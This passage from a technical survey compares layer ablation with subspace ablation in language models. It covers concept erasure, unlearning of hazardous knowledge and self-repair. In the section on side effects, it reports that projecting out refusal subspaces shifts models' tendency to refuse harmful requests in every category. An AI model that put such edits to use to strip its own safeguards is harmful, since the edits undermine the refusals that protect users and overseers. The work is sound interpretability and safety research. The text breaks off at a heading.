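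It is less clear what the subspace contains. The simplest explanation is that earlier layers do the inference and the subspace carries the result, though Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret it as core machinery for logic. A verdict of valid or invalid needs only one dimension. By layer 21 of Qwen, linear probes can read an argument's validity almost perfectly, and a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments in the rank-2 subspace. The fall in rank with depth also fits this explanation, because the remaining layers still need the words of the rule and the fact early on, but only the verdict later. In Gemma, however, the activations cluster by the form of the argument, which could reflect an intermediate step.

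If so, the ablation had an easy target, since multiplication doesn't depend on whether a syllogism is valid. An earlier layer, where the model is still processing the premises, would be a harder test of the precision argument. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest subtracting the directions that several tasks share, which might make the ablation selective at every layer.

Accuracy did fall on one control task, both when Kean and Boix-Adsera ablated the subspace and when they kept only the subspace. The task gives several statements about invented categories, such as "all grixes are plints", and asks whether a named individual belongs to one of them, which can take up to three steps of deduction. The drop from ablation need not count against selectivity, because this is also a logic task. The drop from keeping only the subspace shows that deduction over several steps requires something outside it.

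An earlier version of this control was misleading because its false statements always named a category that the premises didn't mention, so a model could get every question right by checking whether the word had appeared. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one. An ablation that left word matching intact would have seemed to leave deduction intact too. A control is also uninformative if the intact model is already guessing, as Qwen nearly was on a set of visual-style puzzles, where it scored 54% and chance was 50%.

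### When the subspace carries the answer format

Most of the control tasks, like the logic task, require the answer 1 or 2. Controls with these labels survived the ablation at layer 22, so the logic result there can't be explained by a subspace that only carries the choice between those two characters.

Kean and Boix-Adsera ablated Qwen's rank-2 logic subspace at the last layer they searched, then gave the model general-knowledge questions with two options. Accuracy was unaffected when the options were labelled A and B, but fell from 80.5% to 0% when the same options were labelled 1 and 2. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model had probably stopped producing either permitted label. The relative drop, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the original margin over guessing, is 2.6. A value so far above 1 suggests that an ablation has broken the answer format instead of removing knowledge.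 In Gemma, the contrast between the labels was weaker, and accuracy fell somewhat in every format.

The experiment lacks a matched random control, though ablating random rank-2 subspaces would probably have done almost nothing. It would be more informative to run the same search on another task, such as word recall, and test whether ablating the resulting subspace leaves logic intact.

### Side effects between related behaviours

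Arithmetic and word recall have little in common with judging arguments. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LASER, looked for side effects between much more similar behaviours, such as refusing to help with scams and refusing to help with piracy.

They collected 100 requests in each of five categories and recorded the model's activations twice per request, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. The two leading principal components of the differences formed the category's subspace. They projected this subspace out of the stream at one layer and measured the change in

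log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

on requests from every category. A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55. The table shows the size of the change, ignoring its sign and averaging over the last 12 layers.

| Model | Own category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | Random rank-2 subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
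| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

The subspaces clearly matter, since random ones had less than a hundredth of the effect. But they are hardly selective, because the other categories changed 91–96% as much as the target, and the most affected one changed more than the target.

Ablating more directions was less selective. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a rank-1 ablation changed the target category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. At rank 2, the changes were 4.3 and 3.8. Ablating a third direction left the target's change about the same, at 4.2, but raised the change in the others to 5.1. When Sharma and colleagues removed only a fraction of the component for one pair of categories, selectivity did not improve, because the side effect shrank along with the intended effect.

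A second experiment, on eight categories of existing harmful requests, shows that the side effects also differ by direction. The figures are for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and negative figures mean the model became less inclined to refuse.

| Subspace removed | Change in its own category | Range of changes in the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | −4.23 | −4.01 to −3.74 |
| Violence | −2.49 | −2.92 to −2.53 |
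| Cybercrime | −1.33 | −1.60 to −1.24 |
| Illegal goods | +0.07 | −0.29 to +0.03 |
| Disinformation | +0.56 | +0.49 to +0.77 |

Removing the subspace for sexual content lowered the margin on disinformation by 3.74, but removing the disinformation subspace raised the margin on sexual content by 0.58. So the sign of a side effect can depend on which subspace researchers remove.

The changes within each row are very similar, and removing the violence subspace affected violent requests less than it affected any other category. This looks more like a change in the model's general tendency to refuse than the loss of something specific to violence. The method may contribute, because Sharma and colleagues replaced the component with zero instead of its average, which shifts the activations for every prompt by the same extra amount. Random-subspace controls can't rule this out, since they contain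 almost none of the average activation. Repeating the experiment with mean-preserving ablation would show how much of the side effect remains.

All the categories also lead to the same decision, whether to refuse or comply. A similar pattern appeared for sycophancy, where the categories were subjects such as history and mathematics, and the shared decision was whether to agree with the user. The study did not test whether removing a refusal subspace affects sycophancy, or whether either ablation harms an unrelated task. Its results are therefore good evidence that this method cannot isolate one kind of refusal from another, but they don't contradict the separation between logic and arithmetic.

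### A case where choosing layers worked better

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, compared layers with subspaces as targets for adding an ability instead of removing one. They used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B on 3,865 number theory problems and saved the resulting change in the weights, ΔW. They then added this change to the original model, either in full at selected layers or only along selected directions.

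They selected both using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they divided its average activity on number theory by its average activity on other subjects. A layer's score was the highest ratio among its directions, and 14 of the 34 layers scored at least 4.

| Change added to the model | Share of the change kept | Number theory | Algebra |
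|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| Full change, all 34 layers | 100% | 30.0% | 58.1% |
| Full change, 14 selected layers | 100% | 39.4% | 67.0% |
| Projected change, selected layers | 2.1% | 33.9% | 62.1% |

The share kept is the norm of the projected change divided by the norm of the full change. A dictionary 16 times larger raised the share only to 3.5%, and the gain in number theory shrank. Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs are useful for deciding which layers to edit, but not for filtering the edit itself.

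The experiment doesn't show that low-rank edits are ineffective. ΔW was itself low-rank, because LoRA limited it to rank 16 in each matrix. Projecting it onto its own 16 singular directions would have kept all of it, so the projection must have used the wrong directions. The projection was also unusually restrictive because it kept only the part of ΔW that reads from a dictionary direction and writes back to the same one, whereas a useful change may read one feature and write another.

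The projected edit was also more than 50 times smaller than the full edit, after Lei and colleagues multiplied the projected change by 0.70 and the full change by 0.80. On number theory, the full edit significantly improved on the original model and the projected edit did not. But the difference between the two edits, 5.5 points on 540 problems, falls just short of significance by the same kind of test. The full edit scored higher on all seven subjects, so it was probably better.

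Layer selection was also difficult. Raising the score threshold from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers and eliminated nearly all of the gain, but dropping three deep layers from the original 14 also left 11 and kept most of the gain.

How selective a change needs to be also depends on the goal. Lei and colleagues trained the change only on number theory, but it significantly improved five of the seven mathematical subjects. This wider effect is welcome when adding an ability, but an ablation aimed at number theory would be poorly selective if it also damaged algebra and geometry.

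### What precision costs

Targeting a few directions instead of a whole layer requires more choices, more data and usually more computation. The comparison below uses Qwen3-8B, with 256 test questions for every layer and the MVS search run at 15 depths.

| | Whole layer | Rank-2 subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 36 layers | 8,188 adjustable numbers at each layer |
| Data | Any task that can be scored | Labelled or matched examples, or many task prompts |
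| Computation | About 9,500 prompts, forward passes only | 384,000 prompts for one rank and one starting point, with gradients |
| Likely collateral damage | Any function that needs the layer's write | Functions that use overlapping directions |

Searching for directions involves thousands of adjustable numbers, which makes it easier to overfit. The search may find directions that affect only the prompts used to find them, or that change the output without being part of the model's normal computation. Kean and Boix-Adsera's results on unfamiliar phrasings and invented words make the first problem unlikely in their case. Choosing among 36 layers leaves much less room to overfit, but the best-looking layer may still lead partly by chance.

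The examples needed to find a subspace can be scarce. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* finds a direction for giving up correct answers, which required questions on which the model gave in to one user objection and resisted another. Only 75 of 568 trivia questions met that condition in Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by choosing components first and directions second. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, do this in LOCUS, a method for removing hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity or chemistry:

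1. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patch activations between them in both directions. They start with layers, continue with attention and MLP parts, and end with single matrices, keeping the most important 20% each time.
2. In the inputs to the remaining matrices, they find the main directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. They remove any part of these directions that lies in a subspace used for ordinary prompts. If the columns of Q are the resulting directions, each matrix becomes W(I − λQQ^T), where λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength.
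3. They train about 1% of the parameters in these matrices for 100 steps to weaken the knowledge further. Before each update, they remove the directions in weight space that most affect ordinary tasks.

For Qwen3-8B, the whole procedure took 32.5 minutes on one GPU, including 14.2 minutes to find the components. Training the full model to forget took 42.5 minutes, so a precise method can be faster than a broad one if the broad one involves training.

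Leaving out individual steps showed that the choice of components contributed most. Without that step, the method lost far more general ability for the same amount of forgetting. Protecting the directions used for ordinary tasks made a smaller difference. At about 43% accuracy on hazardous questions, it raised the share of general ability retained from 94.8% to 95.7%. Much of the precision may therefore come from choosing the components well, before researchers choose any directions.

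### Making the comparison fair

Suppose that removing a layer causes a relative drop of 0.9 on the target task and 0.3 on the controls, while removing a subspace causes drops of 0.3 and 0.1. The subspace ablation does less collateral damage, but it also does proportionally less to the target. To compare the two fairly, researchers should first adjust them until they harm the target equally. They can do this by removing only a fraction α of each component:

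- Layer: x_{l+1} = x_l + (1 − α)f_l(x_l)
- Subspace: h → h − αP(h − m)

The choice of replacement value may have affected the result of SCALPEL's comparison. To avoid this, the layer version should also use a mean, which adds α times the layer's average write to the first formula.

Das and Roy compared methods at roughly equal forgetting. They trained Qwen3-8B with each method until its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 62.1% to about 39–40%. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows how much of the model's other abilities remained.

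| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 67.4% | 79.8% | 8.42 |
| Training the full model to forget | 56.8% | 68.4% | 14.85 |
| The same, while training it to retain other data | 60.2% | 72.1% | 11.20 |
| Disturbing internal representations | 62.5% | 74.6% | 9.85 |
| LOCUS | 64.9% | 76.8% | 8.91 |

For a relative drop of about 0.6 on hazardous knowledge, LOCUS lowered MMLU by a relative 0.06, and training the full model to forget lowered it by 0.25. The match may be looser than Das and Roy state, because the methods' overall utility scores are the same as in another comparison, where WMDP accuracy ranged from 38.9% for LOCUS to 42.9% for the representation method. Any such mismatch would favour the alternatives, since they would have removed less. Das and Roy's tests at different strengths also show why it helps to compare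 methods at an equal target effect. With weak forgetting, all the methods kept 97–99% of general ability, and a clear gap appeared only with stronger forgetting.

The best controls include tasks closely related to the target as well as unrelated ones. When Das and Roy removed biology from Qwen, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, but cybersecurity fell only from 61.7% to 61.2%, and chemistry from 59.9% to 59.3%. Removing either of the other two subjects was similarly selective. The average squared cosine between the subjects' rank-16 subspaces was 0.08–0.09, about 20 times what random subspaces would have, but low enough that removing one subject had little effect on the others. The side effects were much smaller than in Sharma and colleagues' experiments on kinds of refusal, perhaps because these questions don't all lead to a single shared decision, as the refusals do.

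Each kind of removal also needs its own control. For components, Das and Roy compared their selected components with an equal number chosen at random. The selected components usually had a much larger effect when there were only a few. As the number grew, the gap often narrowed because the random choices included more of the important components. For whole layers, researchers could skip randomly chosen layers and report the first layer separately. For low-rank subspaces, directions that carry as much variance as the target subspace are a better control than random directions. The next section covers other problems with high-rank random subspaces.

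The questions used to choose a layer or a subspace should not be reused to evaluate it. Das and Roy split their hazardous questions into separate sets for finding components, finding directions, training and testing, and chose the rank and strength before looking at the test set. In a comparison with layer removal, researchers should also hold back some control tasks until the end, since they could otherwise pick whichever subspace happened to spare the controls they had.

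The capitulation study did much of this for a single direction. It fixed its hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, then challenged correct answers by expressing doubt, citing an authority, showing distress or mentioning what other people think. The direction was the average difference between the activations when a model gave in and when it held firm on the same question. To qualify, it had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 in distinguishing the two outcomes on questions left out of the fit. AUROC is the probability that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of holding firm, and guessing gives 0.50. The direction also had to outperform directions fitted after shuffling the outcomes within each question. The study then used a separate set of questions to measure how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

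| Model | AUROC | Switches before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation prevented about a quarter of the switches. The negative control was the direction that failed the test in the smallest model, but its interval also includes −4.8, so ablating it may have had just as large an effect. A random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would have been a closer control, because the two models differ in many ways besides the quality of their directions. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes an effect that large, even though its direction passed the test.

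Small differences in how the models run could hide an effect like this. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed about one in ten of the study's outcome labels, so the intact and ablated models need to run with the same software and precision. The experiment covered only trivia questions, so it cannot show whether the ablation damaged other abilities.

None of these five studies removes both a whole layer and a subspace at that layer from the same model and measures the effects on the same task. Lei and colleagues compared layers with directions only for adding an edit, and Das and Roy's alternatives all involved training the model. The most direct way to fill the gap would be to extend Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment by skipping layer 22 of Qwen3-8B on the same tasks. A further test should remove only the part of layer 22's output that lies in the two dimensions. If that had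 little effect on logic accuracy, but ablating the two dimensions from the residual stream still reduced it to chance, the information must have entered the subspace before layer 22.

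## Information that survives the removal of a subspace

Deleting the direction a probe uses does not necessarily delete the information the probe reads. *Refit the Probe* explains why with a two-dimensional example. Suppose a layer writes a property y twice, giving the activation (y, y), and a probe uses only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction gives (0, y). The probe now fails, but a new one trained on the edited activations can read y from the second copy. The effect on the model depends on which copy its later layers use.

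| Later layers use | Accuracy after the ablation | Tempting conclusion | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first copy | Falls to chance | The ablation erased y | The second copy of y is intact |
| The second copy | Does not change | The model doesn't need y | The model needs y and still has it |

The example only works because the probe learned a poor direction. The class means differ along (1, 1), so projecting out that direction would delete both copies, in line with the theorem in *LEACE*. But probes often learn other directions, and many studies ablate whichever one the probe learned.

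### The refit check

Training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the information is still there. *Refit the Probe* applies this check to three tasks in which a model labels every position of a sequence:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd (2 labels)
- S3: the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects (6 labels)
- Dyck-2: how many brackets are open, with two kinds of bracket (11 labels)

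The main experiments use four-layer models with 128-dimensional activations in five designs: a transformer, two versions of a state space model called Mamba, and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Training each design on each task from four random seeds gave 60 models. After the probe's direction was ablated, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. Removing all K − 1 directions that a probe for K classes can use did not prevent a new probe from recovering the information either.

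The models' own accuracy followed both patterns in the table. On Dyck-2, ablating one direction reduced relative accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. On Parity and S3, it reduced relative accuracy by at most 4.9%, which researchers would normally take as a sign that the model does not use the representation. However, the paper is inconsistent about Parity. In its comparison with random directions of similar variance, the same kind of ablation reduces accuracy by 19% in Mamba and 32% in the transformer.

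A new probe can be trained to find the information that remains after ablation, but the model's later layers are fixed and may be unable to use it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that the aim is to learn whether a model already uses a property, not whether it could be retrained to. A large drop in performance after ablation is still good evidence that later layers depend on the deleted direction. For example, Kean and Boix-Adsera's rank-2 ablation reduced logic accuracy to chance, so the later layers depended on something in those two dimensions, even if a new probe could have read the verdict elsewhere. The refit check matters most when the drop is near zero, because it can show that the ablation never removed the property.

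### Erasing until no probe works

Researchers can test whether a model needs the property itself by using INLP to collect directions until no linear probe beats chance, then deleting them all while the model runs. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, erasing grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and measuring how well the model could still predict words. One control removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the erased labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer, to see whether the missing property explained the drop in performance.

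*Refit the Probe* also reports how much a new probe can still read after the erasure. The table gives its results for two pretrained models, fine-tuned on each task from four seeds. Both models have 768 dimensions, and the procedure stopped after removing 256 directions even if a probe still worked. Before erasure, the probes were about 98% accurate. Guessing would score 50% on Parity and 9% on Dyck-2.

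| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop (± standard deviation) | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 53.8% | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 63.5% | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.013 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 256 | 42.0% | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.418 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 256 | 49.2% | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.103 |

On Parity, single-direction ablation had lowered Pythia's performance by at most 3.6% and Mamba's by almost nothing, so the erasure result reverses the conclusion that ablation suggested. In the small models, too, erasure lowered performance by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of design and task for Parity and S3, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces.

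The size of the drops in the pretrained models is much less certain. The erasure reached chance in only 4 of the 16 runs, so a complete erasure might have caused larger drops. The results also varied widely between seeds. A mean of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.35 would fit three runs near 0.9 and one near 0.2.

The finding is also less surprising than it sounds, because the erased property is the answer itself. In the small models, the erasure for Parity and S3 was nearly always at the last layer, just before the linear output step. Removing all linearly decodable information about the answer at that point should destroy the answer almost by definition. The small effect of removing the probe's direction there is more surprising, and it suggests that the output matrix uses other directions to produce the answer.

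### The rank at which removal becomes coarse

Deleting 256 of 768 dimensions removes a third of the space. On Dyck-2, ablating a random subspace of that size caused a drop of 0.418 in Pythia, so much of the 0.92 drop may be unrelated to bracket depth. At that rank, subspace ablation loses much of its advantage over removing a layer.

The small transformer shows the change more clearly. On Dyck-2, removing 32 of its 128 dimensions reduced performance by 0.83 when INLP chose them and by 0.04 when they were random. With 100 dimensions removed, the drops were 0.93 for INLP and 0.59 for random choice. But on Parity, removing about 96 random dimensions reduced performance by only 0.001, probably because parity is a single strong signal at the last layer. Deleting three quarters of the dimensions at random leaves about half of that signal's length, which is still enough to tell two answers apart.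 Dyck-2 is harder because the model must distinguish eleven depths.

Precision therefore does not disappear at a fixed rank. Elazar and colleagues' random controls show how the damage grew in BERT, which also has 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94% because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Random directions removed | Share of the space | Word-prediction accuracy |
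|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3% | 93.9% |
| 133 | 17% | 92.6% |
| 264 | 34% | 89.7% |
| 585 | 76% | 56.5% |
| 738 | 96% | 12.3% |

In a repeat of the experiment with the words hidden, INLP used 820 directions to erase grammatical roles, which is more directions than the space has dimensions. The erasure and its random control both gave 4.67% accuracy, presumably because both had deleted everything.

A better erasure method can avoid most of this damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the BERT experiments. Each method reduced a linear probe's accuracy to roughly that of always guessing the most common class, but LEACE again needed to remove far fewer directions than INLP.

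| Erased property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

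With INLP, random removal did more damage than the erasure in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With LEACE, the erasure always did more damage than its control. Projecting out the differences between class means removed the same number of directions as LEACE and gave similar results. Adding the grammatical-role labels back restored accuracy to about 97% after LEACE but only 87% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had deleted other useful information.

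These results also cast doubt on the claim in *Refit the Probe* that wide layers store parity highly redundantly. Parity has two classes, so removing one direction is enough to make their means equal, but INLP removed an average of 140 directions in Pythia and 255 in Mamba. Those numbers may reflect how INLP searches more than how the models store parity. Ablating the difference of means at the same layers would be a much more precise test.

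Canby and colleagues measured the trade-off between erasing a property and sparing others. They trained separate probes to judge each edit. For a property with k possible values, the completeness of a removal is

1 − [k/(k − 1)]δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the probe's output and equal probabilities for all values. If a probe for singular or plural still gives 90% and 10% after the edit, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Their selectivity score measures how little the edit changes a probe for another property. In BERT, no method scored well on both at every layer, and removing a property was less reliable than changing it to a different value. They did not retrain the judging probes on the edited activations, so even a high completeness score would not rule out surviving information.

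### Language that stays readable

A subspace that captures a property in one dataset may miss part of it in another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found rank-10 language subspaces in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the models' average activations on competition maths problems in eleven languages. They then projected these subspaces out of the activations for 250 simpler problems, translated into the same languages, and tested whether a linear probe could still identify each problem's language.

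Probes trained before the ablation often failed after it. At one chosen layer in each model, their accuracy fell from 100% to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three models, but only to 94.6% in the fourth, R1-Distill. Guessing would score about 9%. Probes retrained after the ablation scored at least 99.7% in every setting. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance, found without language labels, lowered the old probes' accuracy about as much, so their failure was not specific to language.

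The change of dataset probably explains part of this result. Eleven language averages differ along at most ten directions, so projecting out all ten should have stopped any linear probe from identifying the language of the original maths problems. On the new problems, the averages evidently also differed along directions outside that subspace, so the experiment doesn't show that every rank-10 edit would fail. Punglia and colleagues edited one layer at a time and did not run the later layers, so the experiment also can't show whether the models use the surviving information.

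In a separate experiment, they reduced the language component in Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers and amplified it in the later ones while the model read each problem, because earlier work had suggested that this improves reasoning. The table shows the setting with the highest accuracy and the setting with the most answers that were both correct and in the right language.

| Edit | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
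|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Rank 10, half the standard strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Rank 1, standard strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The rank-10 edit improved accuracy but often made the model answer in another language. Showing the model worked examples in English had a similar but more extreme effect, raising accuracy by 1.8 points while sharply reducing answers in the requested language. The rank-10 edit's gain is therefore weak evidence that language information had been interfering with reasoning. The rank-1 edit avoided the language switching, but Punglia and colleagues chose it from 37 settings using the same questions on which they report results, so its small advantage needs to be tested on new questions.

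### Readable information and used information

A probe, like the least-squares one described earlier, can detect information that the model does not use. Elazar and colleagues trained a probe on BERT that identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure harmed word prediction, though six points are too few to estimate a correlation well.

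*Refit the Probe* finds a similar gap between layers. For each layer of three models fine-tuned on Dyck-2, it compares a probe's accuracy with the effect of ablating that probe's direction. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative drop there | Most harmed layer | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
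| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |

The mismatch between readability and the effect of ablation is clearest in Mamba, where the last layer is the most readable but ablation there does almost nothing. In Pythia-160M, the probe is near its maximum accuracy from layer 6 onwards, so tiny differences determine which layer is the most readable. These ablations also remove only a single direction, so they show where a model is sensitive to the probe's direction but not where it depends on the property.

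The same gap appears within a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

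Removing features that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and influence on the model's answer changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features aligned only with the probe mainly changed the probe's own output. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. Some gap was likely from the start, because they had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. Still, alignment with a probe was a poor guide to a feature's effect on the model.

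A direction can separate two behaviours perfectly yet have little influence on either. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-4-12B either to invent confident details or to admit uncertainty, and took the average difference between the activations during the two kinds of response. At layer 42, this direction perfectly separated the two sets of prompts for 30 questions, with the averages about nine standard deviations apart. But subtracting twice that difference from the activations lowered the model's score for inventing details only from 96.8 to 95.3 out of 100.

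Perfect separation was easier to achieve because every prompt in a set contained the same instruction, and the direction may have identified that instruction without controlling the behaviour. The test also subtracted a fixed vector, whereas ablation removes each activation's component along the direction. The result was unusual, since the same intervention had a much larger effect in most of the other 29 combinations of model and persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, it reduced the score for an evil persona from 85.8 to 18.0.

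### Information that linear erasure cannot reach

All the erasure methods described so far remove only what a linear classifier can detect. Suppose a property is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so no linear classifier can separate them and LEACE changes nothing. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent, and an MLP could learn the same distinction.

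One of the small Mamba models may have used a nonlinear code of this kind. After INLP removed 23 directions at its last layer, a new linear probe identified parity only 51.4% of the time, but the model still solved the task without any loss. The final rescaling before the output is nonlinear and might have made parity readable again, or the probe may have missed a linear signal. *Refit the Probe* reports that nonlinear probes improve on linear ones by at most 0.75 points at the layers it focuses on, but that comparison uses intact activations, where the linear probes are already over 99% accurate. Training nonlinear probes after the erasure would be more informative.

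Elazar and colleagues found that information erased from one layer of BERT can reappear in later layers. They erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than in the intact model. They had erased the information from every token except BERT's special markers, so later layers probably reconstructed it from nonlinear traces, though small linear remnants or the markers could also have contributed.

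Nonlinear erasure is harder because it must protect against many kinds of nonlinear classifier. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) hid gender reasonably well from the type of classifier used during erasure, but other nonlinear classifiers still recovered it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that several later methods also left gender recoverable. Their method trains a series of small networks to minimise a measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the unwanted property, while preserving information needed for another task. It protects much better against nonlinear classifiers, but it reshapes the whole representation instead of removing a few directions.

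Projection can also weaken nonlinear traces if it deletes enough of the space. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that the property became steadily harder to recover as the projector kept fewer dimensions. Stronger erasure therefore has the same problem as high-rank ablation.

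## How the rest of the network responds to a removal

The damage that researchers measure after an ablation combines what the removed part contributed with how the later parts reacted to their changed inputs. To separate the two, researchers distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. Both are usually measured on the logit of the correct answer, the score that the model converts into a probability. The direct effect is what the component's own write adds to that logit. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let all later parts recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

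self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Two different mechanisms can produce the same self-repair. In both networks below, the first component adds 2 to the logit before ablation.

| Second component | Its write, before and after | Logit, before and after | Self-repair |
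|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts 70% of the first one's write | −1.4 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | 1.4 |
| Writes only when the first one is missing | 0 and +1.4 | 2 and 1.4 | 1.4 |

The logit falls by 0.6 in each case. The first network has no backup, because the second component has nothing left to oppose. Much of the research on self-repair is about which of these mechanisms language models use.

### From attention layers to single neurons

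McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. While the model completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced each layer's attention output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Several late MLPs also lowered the answer's logit less than before, so the example seems to contain both mechanisms in the table.

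DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the model can't have learned the repair from training with missing parts. The repair was incomplete, so ablation still lowered the answer's logit on average. But for most layers and prompts the direct effect was larger than the total effect, and the two were poorly correlated except in late layers.

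Rushing and Nanda suspected that ablating a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. They ablated single attention heads in several models, using a million tokens of ordinary text for most of the models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was just as irregular as for whole layers. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

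Part of this repair comes from the rescaling of the stream before the output. Let S and S' be the factors that the model divides the stream by before and after the ablation. If no later component reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which puts S/S' above 1 and increases the contribution of everything else in the stream. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a rescaling of only 2% offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, S/S' exceeded 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation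 and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the weakening of the late MLPs to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP often made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, where they examined such neurons more closely, most opposed the head's output, and did so less after the head was ablated. Different neurons did this on different prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

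### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

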